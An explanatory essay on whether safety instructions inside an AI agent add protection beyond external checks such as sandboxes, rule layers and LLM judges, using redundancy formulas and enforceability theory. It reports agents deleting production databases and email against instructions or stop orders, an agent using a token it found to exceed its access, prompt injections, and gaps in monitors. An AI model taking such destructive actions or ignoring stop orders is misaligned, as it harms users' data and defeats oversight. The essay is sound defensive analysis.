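# When safety instructions inside an AI agent's model add protection beyond external checks

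## Safeguards inside the model and checks outside it

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as running commands or sending email. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent may delete a file before anyone notices its mistake. Developers therefore usually train and instruct the model to avoid harmful actions, and also put separate mechanisms around it that inspect its actions, block some of them and limit what the rest can reach.

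An *in-model safeguard* is anything that makes the model itself less likely to propose a harmful action. An *external check* is a mechanism outside the model that inspects, blocks or limits its actions. A deployment's *stack* is all the safeguards that protect it, both in-model and external. People who build agents disagree about how much in-model safeguards still lower the risk once good external checks are in place. The answer depends a good deal on where in the agent's work each safeguard acts.

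### The path of an action

Anthropic's policy post *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent's work as a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. The post divides the agent into four parts: the model, the tools it can use, the environment it runs in (which determines the files and systems within reach), and the *harness*, meaning the instructions and guardrails the model works under. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses the word more broadly, for all the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and has effects outside itself. The broader sense is more useful here because a language model only produces text. Other software has to carry out the actions described in that text, and a developer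 can place a check between the model and that software.

Suppose a company gives a coding agent access to two databases. One is a test copy that can be safely deleted, and the other is the production database, which holds the live customer records. The agent's prompt includes the instruction "never delete production data", and every command it proposes goes through an external check before it runs. A developer then types, "The tests are slow, clear out the old customer records."

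1. The harness assembles the *context*, the text the model will work from: the standing instructions, the developer's request, a description of each tool, and the results of any earlier steps.
2. The model reads the context and writes a proposal. Say it mistakes the production database for the test copy and proposes a command that would empty the live customer table. Safety training and the written instruction both act at this point. They change the odds that the model writes this command instead of a harmless one, or instead of a question to the developer.
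3. The harness holds the command back while the external checks examine it. Fixed rules may compare it with a list of forbidden patterns, a second language model may judge it against the request, and a person may get a prompt asking for approval.
4. If the command passes, it runs with whatever access the environment grants. An agent whose login can only read the production database will get an error message at this stage, however the earlier checks ruled.
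5. The result, whether success, error or refusal, goes back into the context, and the loop starts again.

The mistake in step 2 is an ordinary one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about its coding agent, lists examples from an internal incident log. They include attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) against a production database, and the deletion of remote code branches after the agent misread an instruction. Anthropic groups the causes of dangerous actions into four types. An agent may be overeager, understanding the goal but going further than the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake about how far an action reaches, as in the database example. It may follow a *prompt injection*, an instruction that an attacker has planted in a web page or file the agent reads. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own,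 which Anthropic reported not seeing in practice. A stack has to handle all four, and a safeguard that works well against one may do little against another.

### What developers put inside the model

Safety training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of its coding models, describes a case similar to the database example. OpenAI had found that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made during their work. It therefore added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and rewards shape its later behavior, and it rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. The score on a test of destructive-action avoidance rose from 0.76 for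 the preceding model to 0.88, according to a table that the vendor OwnYourAI reproduces. In September 2026 OpenAI described its newer GPT-6 Astra as significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions in realistic workplace settings.

Developers also train models to stop and ask. Anthropic builds training scenarios with ambiguous requests and reinforces pausing rather than making assumptions. In use, Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often on complex tasks.

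The other kind of in-model safeguard is the *safety instruction*, which is text in the model's prompt, such as "Never delete production data." Anthropic gives the example of an expenses agent whose harness includes an instruction never to submit a claim without the user's confirmation. To handle conflicting edits, OpenAI not only trained the model with the simulated user but also added an instruction to the prompt of Codex CLI, its command-line coding agent, to clear up such conflicts with the user before proceeding. An instruction takes almost no effort to write, and a company can include details that no model developer could have trained for, such as the name of its own production server.

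Although the instruction sits in the harness, it isn't an outer layer, because it works only by influencing what the model proposes and can't stop a model that disregards it. The same is true of some safeguards that look more mechanical. Claude Code's auto mode includes a probe, separate from the agent, that scans web pages, files and other tool results for prompt injections. When the probe finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the agent's context, which helps only if the model heeds it.

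### What they put outside it

Anthropic has split the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. *Limited permissions* mainly reduce the possible damage by giving the agent access only to the files, accounts and networks its task requires. A *sandbox* is a closed-off environment that enforces such limits. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex runs in a sandbox by default, with no network access and permission to edit files only in the user's current project. On a user's own machine, the operating system enforces these limits. Separate databases also limit damage. In July 2025 the agent of Replit, a coding platform, deleted data from a customer's production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the live system. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded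 by announcing automatic separation of development and production databases.

A *rule layer* is an external check that uses fixed rules and no language model. In the running example, it might reject any command that contains both the words for deleting a table and the address of the production server. Claude Code's rule layer mostly approves actions rather than blocking them. It has a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read files or search text, and these run immediately. Users can add their own rules, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run.

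Whatever the rules leave undecided can go to an *LLM judge*, a language model that serves as an external check on another model's proposed actions. In Claude Code the judge works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no and leans toward blocking, and only the actions it flags go on to a slower stage that reasons about them. The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, and nothing else. Anthropic strips out the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot argue the judge into a bad decision. For the database command, the judge would have in front of it a request to clear out old records and a command that empties a live table, and it would have to decide whether the one authorizes the other. (On 52 real overeager actions, the first published version let 17% through.)

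OpenAI combines the sandbox and the LLM judge differently. Codex can work freely inside its sandbox, and the judge reviews only requests to act outside it. OpenAI says the judge, a separate Codex agent, grades each request by weighing the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. It can approve low-risk actions, and also high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorization, according to OpenAI. Two products that advertise an LLM judge may therefore send it quite different sets of actions.

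*Human approval* is the oldest of these checks. The agent shows a command and waits for a person to approve it. Developers have lately been replacing this check because people stop reading the commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In one study, 1,053 paid testers stopped a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the LLM judge stopped 89% of the same commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made the judge the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans, though it still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems.

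### The OpenClaw inbox

Training persists from one session to the next, but an instruction lasts only as long as it stays in the context. The *context window*, the amount of text a model can take in at once, is finite, so in a long session the harness has to cut or condense earlier text. Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, warned that cutting can remove safety instructions placed at the start and that a summary can leave out subtle constraints. They recommended "pinning" such instructions so that they stay in the context.

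A few months later Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, appears to have met this problem. Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their email, calendar and other accounts. She asked it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting email in bulk. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot Yue posted on February 23, 2026, in which she writes "Do not do that" and then "STOP OPENCLAW" while the agent keeps issuing commands to clear out everything old. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it had deleted hundreds of messages by then.

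Yue wrote that the arrangement had worked for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, the condensing of earlier context to make room, and the agent lost her original instruction in the process. Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that the episode was discussed on the main stage of the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, where the researcher Kate Crawford asked how anyone else could delegate safely if Meta's own safety staff could not.

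The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Yue said she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and that she might have missed one. A lost instruction also does not explain why the agent carried on after it received new messages telling it to stop. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts that when Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. That reply is weak evidence either way, since her question had just put the instruction back in front of the model. Yue described no external check between the agent and the mailbox, so the request to wait was the only safeguard. The agent's proposed remedy was to write the request into its memory as a hard rule, which is another safety instruction.

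### Two opposed claims

Some months after Replit's accident, a case much like the running example gave critics of written rules their best evidence. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and recent backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent had run into a credential problem and used an access token it found, which turned out to permit the deletion. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* notes that the data was eventually recovered, and that some details deserve caution because they come from the chatbot. One of these is the agent's admission that it had broken a written rule against destructive commands, which is quoted in TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*.

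In *The Nine-Second Database Deletion*, Vaughan (2026) concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforced", and points out that there was no sandbox and no approval step for the command. Vaughan's point is that PocketOS needed an enforced limit, not that such a limit would have made its written rule unnecessary. One could go further and argue that it would. If an external check stops every command that would delete production data, it does so whether or not the prompt forbids them. On this view, the instruction only changes how often the agent hesitates, and an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of its usefulness.

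The opposite claim is that **two layers are far safer than one**. It comes from *defense in depth*, the use of several safeguards so that if some fail, the others still prevent harm. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea through nuclear power, aviation and computer security. It cites the US nuclear regulator's definition, which calls for "multiple independent and redundant layers of defense" so that nobody relies exclusively on any single one. Its example is a bomber that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation sequence. The fall disengaged one of that bomb's four safety mechanisms and the breakup of the aircraft defeated two more, but the fourth prevented the detonation.

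Anthropic writes that two layers of its auto mode "compound", because a prompt injection has to get past the probe that scans incoming text and then produce a command that the judge accepts. By the same reasoning, a disaster with the coding agent requires the model to ignore its instruction and the check to let the command through, which should happen much less often than either failure alone. If the failures are independent, their probabilities multiply. After its GPT-5.6 model had deleted some users' files, mostly in sessions with the sandbox and the LLM judge switched off, OpenAI acted in July 2026 as though both layers mattered. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that the company began changing the instructions it gives the model, steering users toward safer permission settings, and adding further safeguards, all at the same time.

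## What it means for a safeguard to be redundant

OpenAI made these changes together, so the results could not show whether any one of them would have been enough alone. People who would drop the instruction in such a case call it redundant, a word reliability engineers use as praise. The word has at least three meanings here, and someone who switches between them can argue for almost any conclusion.

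Engineers call a hospital's backup generator redundant because it is a *spare*, which sits idle until the mains supply fails and then takes over. A safety instruction can also act as a spare, because when a user switches off the sandbox and the LLM judge, only the model's training and instructions are left.

A part can also be *superfluous*, meaning the system would fail in exactly the same cases without it. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) simulated an agent behind a strict rule layer, then added a human reviewer for the most severe actions. The reviewer did not change any measure of attack success, because the rules had already blocked every action severe enough to need review.

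A safeguard may also have made no difference so far because the cases that need it haven't come up. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested a filter that rejects prompts containing improbable strings of text. It blocked none of 100 attack prompts written in fluent sentences, but all 100 that ended in a machine-optimized suffix. A developer who had tried only the fluent attacks would have discarded the filter. A safeguard's lack of effect so far shows that it is redundant only if future cases resemble past ones.

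### Marginal contribution

The case for removing an instruction depends on whether it is superfluous, which can be defined numerically. A safeguard's *miss rate* is the share of harmful cases it fails to stop. The *joint miss rate* is the share that none of the safeguards stops. A safeguard's *marginal contribution* is how much the joint miss rate falls when a developer adds it to the others, and the safeguard is superfluous if that number is zero.

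How well a safeguard works alone is a poor guide to whether it is redundant. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards on 560 agent actions that should be blocked. Adding a pack of cloud-computing rules to an existing rule layer cut that layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that a stack of three LLM judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the actions by itself but caught a few that the judges had missed.

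A safeguard's marginal contribution depends on which other safeguards are in place. If two checks are identical, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both removes the protection they provide. The contribution can also be negative. In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) replayed fixed attacks against teams of agents running a simulated nuclear control room, and found that the same set of guardrails could lower the attacks' success against one model and raise it against another.

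For two safeguards there is an exact formula. Let p1 be the miss rate of the instruction and p2 that of the check, both measured on the same harmful cases. Then:

joint miss rate = p1·p2 + φ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

The first term is the joint miss rate if the misses are unrelated. The second term corrects for overlap using φ, the *correlation of misses*, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and positive when the two safeguards tend to miss the same cases. The joint rate cannot exceed the smaller of p1 and p2, since a case that gets past both safeguards must get past the better one.

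Suppose each safeguard misses 10% of harmful cases. The formula then reduces to 1% + 9% × φ. The check alone lets through 100 of every 1,000 harmful cases. Adding the instruction changes that number as follows.

| Correlation of misses (φ) | Joint miss rate | Cases per 1,000 stopped only by the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90 |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54 |
| 1 | 10% | 0 |

The middle row is plausible, since Yang's pairs of LLM judges had a median φ of 0.43. In that row, the instruction still removes more than half of the cases that the check would have let through, so it is far from redundant despite the correlation.

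However, a low φ can still mean complete redundancy when the miss rates differ. If an instruction misses 30% of cases and a check misses 5%, the largest possible φ is only about 0.35. At that value, the instruction also misses every case the check misses, so it adds no protection. A reader who sees "0.35" without the two miss rates could easily take it as a sign that the safeguards tend to miss different cases.

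The formula also shows that a safety instruction can't both be superfluous and add depth to the same stack. If the layers' failures are strongly correlated, the instruction is closer to superfluous and adds less depth. A company therefore can't consistently tell its customers that two layers protect their data while telling its engineers that one layer only repeats the other. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises the same problem for families of alignment techniques, whose combined protection depends on whether they fail together.

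An instruction may not be worth having even if its misses are only weakly correlated with those of the external check. If the check misses one harmful case in 10,000, an instruction can catch at most that one additional case.

### The order in which they act

The formula treats the two safeguards as if each gave a verdict on the same case, but in an agent the check sees only what the model has already proposed. When the instruction works, there is often no harmful command for the check to examine. Alotaibi and Ahmed give a similar warning about their own stack, in which one safeguard can alter the input that reaches the next. It is therefore safer to start from the rate of harm itself:

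harm per task = harmful proposals per task × share of those proposals that the check misses

A safety instruction reduces the number of harmful actions the model proposes, but whether it reduces harm depends on *which* proposals it prevents. For example, an agent without the instruction might make 100 harmful proposals in a month, of which the external check lets 10 through. With the instruction, the model might make only 20.

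The instruction prevents 80 of the 100 harmful proposals, but the number of accidents it avoids depends on how many of those 80 the check would have missed. If the 80 were a representative sample, they included about 8 of the 10 that would have got past the check, and about 2 accidents remain. If they were all blatant commands that the check would have caught anyway, there are still 10 accidents. If they included all 10 commands that deceive the check, there are no accidents.

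The instruction also changes the check's measured miss rate. In the case with 10 remaining accidents, the check now misses 10 proposals out of 20, so the rate rises from 10% to 50% even though the check hasn't changed. A check behind a working instruction is measured only on the proposals that the instruction failed to prevent. To get the p2 that the formula needs, the developer has to run the check on the proposals that the model makes *without* the instruction.

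### The argument for removing the instruction

With these distinctions in hand, the case against the instruction can be stated with some care.

1. The check covers the harm in question, and every action that could cause that harm passes through it.
2. Whatever harmful action the check misses, the instruction would have failed to prevent as well.
3. The check rarely fails outright, or the instruction fails with it when it does.
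4. Conditions stay as they were when the developer tested the stack.
5. Removing the instruction does not make the check's work harder.
6. The instruction has a cost.

Therefore, the developer should remove the instruction.

Premise 2 says that when the check misses a harm, the instruction always fails to prevent it too. This is a very strong claim, and a sensible defender would settle for "nearly always". Its plausibility also depends on premise 1. If the check does not cover some harm, it misses every instance, so premise 2 requires that the instruction never prevents that harm either, which is hard to believe of an instruction written to prevent it.

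Under the second half of premise 3, a fault that disables both safeguards supports the argument, even though it is bad for the database's owner, because an instruction that fails along with the check can't serve as a backup. Premise 4 is needed because an instruction that has made no difference so far may still make one later. Premise 5 is needed because the check's inputs come from the model, which will behave differently once the instruction is gone.

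Premises 1 to 5 establish only that removing the instruction adds little or no risk, which isn't a reason to remove it. If the instruction had no drawbacks, even the slightest chance that it would prevent an accident would justify keeping it, so the argument also depends on premise 6.

### What the instruction costs

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) makes the case for deleting a requirement from the prompt once a rule layer enforces it. Deleting it saves text and may help the model follow the remaining instructions, since models struggle when there are too many. The paper also gives a counterargument: an agent that knows the rule can act correctly at once instead of running into an error message. It doesn't settle the matter, because its experiments kept the full policy in the prompt throughout, and it notes that the trade-off has received little attention.

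The clearest evidence that safety instructions can reduce how many tasks an agent completes comes from instructions to stop and ask. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave agents office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and counted any change the user had not authorized, such as a comment on a linked ticket when the user had asked only for an email reply. On 115 of the tasks, the researchers added an instruction to ask before contacting anyone outside the workspace or changing anything the user had not named. With GPT-5.4, runs with unauthorized changes fell from 18.3% to 5.2% (15 fewer runs), and completed tasks fell from 95.7% to 79.1% (19 fewer tasks). The benchmark automatically counts ambiguous tasks as completed, so all 19 came from the 70 tasks with a clear request, where the agent had less reason to ask.

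This overstates how much the instruction hinders the agent, because the test ended when the agent asked its question, and nobody answered. A real user would often say "yes, go ahead" and get the task done a minute later. In practice, the instruction would cause something closer to 19 interruptions than 19 failures, although an agent that runs overnight may have nobody to ask.

Safety instructions can also make models refuse harmless requests. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), an instruction to consider potential harm before answering raised GPT-5.2's refusal rate on harmless but sensitive-sounding requests from 2.3% to 13.3%, and that of the smaller GPT-oss-20b from 4.7% to 11.7%. The same instruction made the models considerably safer on harmful requests.

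Instructions can also raise an agent's running costs without reducing its success rate. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) studied the files of standing instructions that programmers leave for coding agents. The agents generally followed the instructions. They tested and explored more, took more steps and cost more to run, but the number of tasks they solved did not change significantly. These were mostly not safety instructions, but a safety instruction that makes an agent double-check its work would presumably add steps too.

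Other safety text has reduced utility very little. *AIRGuard* (2026) put a security policy in an agent's prompt and cut successful attacks from 22% to 17%, while the agent's utility score stayed at 86%. A full external guard cut successful attacks to 4% but lowered the utility score to 75%. Aljumaily and colleagues found a similar effect from safety text in a 7-billion-parameter model. A written guardrail cut the share of attacks the model obeyed from 86% to 55%, and the model still completed nearly all of its ordinary tasks.

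Premise 6 is therefore secure for instructions that tell the agent to stop, ask or refuse. It is much weaker for a narrow prohibition such as "never delete production data", which forbids something that users of a coding agent almost never want. The worst losses come from training, and an operator can't undo them by editing the prompt. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), fine-tuning a model for safety cut its accuracy on a test of multi-step tool use from 64% to 17%, because the model largely stopped using tools.

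### A break-even calculation

Whether a cost is worth paying depends on how bad the prevented harm is and how much of it the check would have stopped anyway. Call the harm prevented by the instruction, with no check in place, B runs. Call the number of tasks lost L. Let m be the share of those B harms that would have got past the check. With the check in place, the instruction prevents only m × B harms and still loses L tasks. It pays for itself when

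cost of one harm ÷ cost of one lost task > L ÷ (m × B)

For GPT-5.4 in the office tasks, L is 19 and B is 15. Without a check, m is 1 and the break-even ratio is 1.27, so the instruction is worthwhile if an unauthorized change is at least 1.27 times as bad as a lost task. With a check that misses 10% of those changes, the ratio rises to 12.7. A 10% miss rate is realistic for an LLM judge, because three models serving as external guards in *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) missed about 10% to 17% of violations.

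The ratios below come from the same calculation for the other models tested in *Task Success Is Not Enough*. One row uses a gentler instruction, which told the agent to list its intended changes before making them.

| Model and instruction | Fewer runs with unauthorized changes (of 115) | Fewer tasks completed | Break-even ratio, no check | Break-even ratio, check misses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
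| GPT-5.4, ask first | 15 | 19 | 1.27 | 12.7 |
| Kimi K2.5, ask first | 15 | 16 | 1.07 | 10.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus, ask first | 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus, list changes first | 13 | 2 | 0.15 | 1.5 |

A stray comment on an internal ticket is probably not 12.7 times as bad as an unfinished task. If such a comment is the worst that can happen, a developer with a decent check could reasonably drop the instruction to ask first. But if losing a production database is 10,000 times as bad as an unfinished task, the instruction is worth keeping at GPT-5.4's rates unless the check misses no more than about one in 8,000 of the deletions that the instruction would have prevented.

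These figures could overstate the instruction's benefit because the researchers chose tasks with an unusual number of traps. In everyday work, the instruction would prevent fewer harms for each task it delays. The figures could also overstate the harm from delays, since the calculation counts what may be a short interruption as a lost task. The larger uncertainty is m, which equals the check's ordinary miss rate only if the instruction prevents a representative sample of harmful proposals. If the instruction prevents only what the check would have caught, m is zero and the instruction isn't justified, however severe the harm.

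### Measuring redundancy directly

A developer can test whether a safeguard is redundant by running the same set of tasks under four conditions: with neither safeguard, with only the instruction, with only the check, and with both. Some of the tasks should offer an opportunity for harm and some should not. Each task needs several repeats because models vary from run to run. The developer records what the model proposed, what the system carried out, and how many harmless tasks were completed.

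The instruction's marginal contribution is the harm rate with only the check minus the harm rate with both safeguards. The difference between the rate with neither safeguard and the rate with only the instruction instead measures the instruction's effect in a deployment with no check. The harm rate with both safeguards also shows whether their misses overlap. If the misses were unrelated, this rate would equal the two single-safeguard rates multiplied together and divided by the rate with neither. A higher rate suggests that the safeguards tend to miss the same cases.

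Most published comparisons lack one or more of the conditions. In *GuardianAgentBench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared six models with no added defense, with safety instructions, and with an LLM-based guardrail. The instructions added 0.4 points to Claude Opus 4.5's overall score and the guardrail added 5.7, but the researchers reported no condition with both. Instructions that add so little alone might still prevent some failures that the guardrail misses. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* included the policy in the prompt in every condition, so it lacks a test of code enforcement alone. With the policy in its prompt, GPT-5 broke enforceable rules in 20% of airline-booking tasks, and in none once code enforced them.

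Aljumaily and colleagues came closest. They gave two small open models 13 tasks in which a document or message contained an attacker's instruction, with 156 attack runs per condition. Their strictest rule layer limited the agent to the actions its current task required. Their in-prompt defense labeled untrusted text as such, and they combined it with a detector for planted instructions. The table lists attacks the model went along with separately from attacks that succeeded.

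| Condition | Smaller model: proposed | Smaller model: carried out | Larger model: proposed | Larger model: carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| In-prompt defense and detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Rule layer | 64% | 1% | 84% | 8% |
| Both | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The larger model's results contradict premise 2. All the attacks that got past the rule layer came from a single task, in which the attacker wanted a false statement in a status report. The agent had permission to write the report, and the rules could not check whether it was true. Adding the in-prompt defense and detector stopped all of these attacks, a marginal contribution of nearly 8 percentage points. This did not reduce the number of tasks the larger model completed, but the smaller model completed 44% of harmless tasks with both defenses, against 71% with the rule layer alone.

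This test still doesn't isolate the effect of a written instruction, because the detector was the same model called a second time to classify text, which makes it partly an external check. The researchers also tested a plain written guardrail, but not behind the strict rule layer. The attacks were also fixed in advance. When the researchers instead simulated a model that obeyed the attacker completely, adding the in-prompt defense and detector to the rule layer left attack success unchanged at 23%.

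With the smaller model, the rule layer let through only 2 of 156 attacks. If the two defenses' misses were unrelated, about a third of one attack would be expected to get past both, so observing zero is almost no evidence about whether their misses overlap. The better the check, the more runs it takes to see whether the instruction adds anything. By the usual statistical standards, telling a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% requires roughly 4,700 runs in each condition.

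## What an external check can see and enforce

A developer learns nothing about harms that the test tasks leave out, even with 4,700 runs in each condition. Premise 1 of the argument for removing the instruction is partly about such harms. The premise is that the check covers the harm in question and that every action that could cause that harm passes through the check.

A check's *coverage* is the set of harms it can see and stop, and its accuracy is how often it decides correctly about the cases that reach it. Suppose a rule layer recognizes every database command that deletes customer data, but the agent can also erase the disk that holds the database through the cloud provider's interface, which the rules don't cover. If 950 of 1,000 harmful actions are database commands and 50 are requests to the cloud provider, the rule layer misses 5%. An LLM judge that receives all 1,000 actions and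 misjudges 50 also misses 5%. But if the agent's work shifts toward managing cloud servers, the rule layer's miss rate will approach 100%, while the judge's may barely change.

To stop a harmful action, a check must receive it, have the information that distinguishes it from a harmless one, and interpret that information correctly. Engineers use the term *complete mediation* when every action passes through a check. Premise 1 concerns the first two requirements, mediation and information. A published miss rate usually combines failures of all three.

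*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) presents a design in which the model only proposes actions, and a control layer compares each proposal with the true state of the system. The paper proves that the layer keeps the agent within policy if every change goes through the layer and the layer has complete context. A prototype for cloud infrastructure stopped every unsafe action in the paper's benchmark. The proof can't be used to support premise 1, because its two assumptions are almost the same as that premise.

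When a check lacks information it needs, the gap is easy to overlook because nothing appears to go wrong. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, tested an AI assistant inside a working business application, with 25 trials per condition. When they disabled their own safety layers, the application's ordinary permission checks still caught most violations. Two changes to the wrong record got through because the user had permission to make such a change and the request was well formed. The checks applied their rules correctly to both requests, but had no information about which record the user meant. Sohail and Haider handle this by having the user choose between similar records and confirm the change.

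### Schneider's limit

Some gaps remain even when a check receives every action. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program run and halt it before a forbidden step. Such a monitor must decide from the steps so far, without information about what the program will do next or would have done in other circumstances.

The result is that a monitor of this kind can enforce only *safety properties*, a technical term for rules of the form "this never happens". It is much narrower than "safety" in everyday use. A safety property meets three conditions, and each follows from something the monitor lacks:

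1. The rule judges each run by itself, since the monitor watches only one run.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can repair it. The monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope of a repair, because the run might end first.
3. A run that breaks the rule does so at some definite step. Otherwise there is no moment at which to halt it.

A monitor can enforce "Never send a message after reading a file" because it only has to track whether the program has read a file yet. It can't enforce "Every customer who pays gets the service", because the service might still arrive however long the customer has waited. Even blocking everything else a paid seller tries to do wouldn't make the seller deliver.

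Adding a deadline can make a rule enforceable, depending on how the deadline is measured. Schneider considers a rule that limits how long anyone may wait for a shared resource. A monitor can enforce a limit measured in program steps by halting the program. A limit in seconds is still a safety property, but the monitor can't enforce it because time keeps passing after the program halts. So a rule must be a safety property to be enforceable, but that isn't always enough.

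An external check that can only block actions can't prevent harm caused by an agent's failure to act. If an agent is supposed to renew a security certificate before it expires, the check can block wrong actions, but it can't make the agent renew the certificate. An instruction may prompt the agent to do so.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends the result to agents whose actions can't be undone. A fixed gate in front of the tools can enforce exactly the safety properties it can represent, provided it receives correct answers to the questions each rule depends on. One of Ray's examples is an assistant that handles email and payments. Code can add up the day's transfers to enforce a cap, and it can block all messages after the user revokes access. But "never email personal information to an unapproved recipient" depends on whether a text contains personal information, which only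 a fallible judge can decide. Although this rule has the right logical form, its enforcement is only as reliable as the judge.

### Three rules for an agent

"Never delete production data" is a safety property, because a deletion happens at a definite step and, without a backup, can't be repaired later. But data can be deleted in many ways. Schneider warns of the same problem with sending messages, since a program may have many ways to send one, some obscure, and the monitor's author has to find them all. An agent with a command line can drop a table, overwrite its rows with blanks, erase the disk, or shorten a retention period so that the records expire overnight. A rule layer that looks for forbidden commands will probably miss some of these. A database that gives the agent read-only access doesn't need a list of commands, because it refuses every change made through that login, but it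 can't stop an agent that reaches the disk some other way.

"Do not mislead the user" is harder to enforce. A false statement occurs at a definite step, but a check has to detect that it is false. Aljumaily and colleagues' rule layer failed to do this when it let the false status report through. An LLM judge could compare the report with the logs, but it would make some errors. Misleading by omission is closer to the case of the seller who never delivers, where there is no definite step to check. A developer could block the agent's final message until it mentions the failed backup, but the check would first have to detect that the backup had failed. And a check between the model and its tools may never receive an ordinary chat reply, which goes straight to the user.

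The rule "delete only what the owner no longer needs" depends on facts that may not be recorded anywhere in the system. Two users with identical folders might type the same request to clear out old files, when one of them will need the 2019 invoices for a tax audit in March. The agent proposes the same command for both, and the check receives the same information, so it has no basis for treating them differently. Allowing the command deletes invoices one user needs, while blocking it stops the other from clearing out junk. A better judge with the same information would have the same problem. Ray gives the general result that, for a given amount of information, there is a best possible trade-off between missed violations and false blocks, and no combination of judges using that information can beat it.

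The model has no information about the audit either, unless it has received more information than the check, as it often has. For example, it may have found a letter from the tax office in the folder, which would never be given to Claude Code's judge. An instruction to look or ask before deleting can then prevent a harm that the check can't.

A developer can also replace the rule with one that code can enforce, such as "delete nothing without the owner's confirmation" or "keep deleted files for 90 days". Confirmation helps only if people read what they are confirming, and the testers in Anthropic's study mostly did not. Keeping deleted files seems better where storage is cheap.

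### Leaks that no single run reveals

Schneider's first condition also excludes many rules about information. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that may tell colleagues when its user is free, but may not let the reasons for busy periods affect what it tells them. Suppose it offers Tuesday if a busy block on Monday is an ordinary meeting, but Thursday if the same block is a confidential interview. The user is free on both days, so neither offer looks wrong. To see the leak, someone would have to compare two runs that differ only in the reason for the busy block.

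The paper proves that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm detects none of these leaks. A stricter monitor could block every message once the assistant has read the reason, but it would also block the honest ones. In the paper's test, nine language models judging individual actions almost always approved them, but the same models flagged the problem when shown both runs together. None of the six existing guardrails surveyed in the paper compares runs.

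An external check with more information could prevent another kind of failure. In 22 of 60 runs, an agent running on an open model took a series of steps that were each permitted but together exceeded the user's consent. A guard that checked each step against the user's intent made no measurable difference, while a guard that considered the steps together eliminated the failure. In a separate audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every class of violation, and Pandey and colleagues comment that it was safe "because the model behaves". For the scheduling leak, premise 1 is false of every guardrail they surveyed, so the protection has to come from the model.

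### How many written rules code can enforce

The theorems do not show how common these awkward cases are. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* gives a rough count for three assistants. Two came from benchmarks with written policies, and the researchers treated each sentence of those policies as a possible requirement. The third, a medical-records assistant, had no written policy, so the researchers used language models to draft one, partly through an automated hazard analysis. They excluded sentences that placed no feasible requirement on the agent, then asked whether any of six mechanisms could enforce each remaining sentence without a language model. The mechanisms were checks on a tool's inputs, limits on output format, rules about the order of actions, tracking of information flow, hard-coded confirmation steps and fixed message templates.

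| Assistant | Requirements | Enforceable by code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline booking | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| In-car voice control | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| Total | 126 | 93 | 74% |

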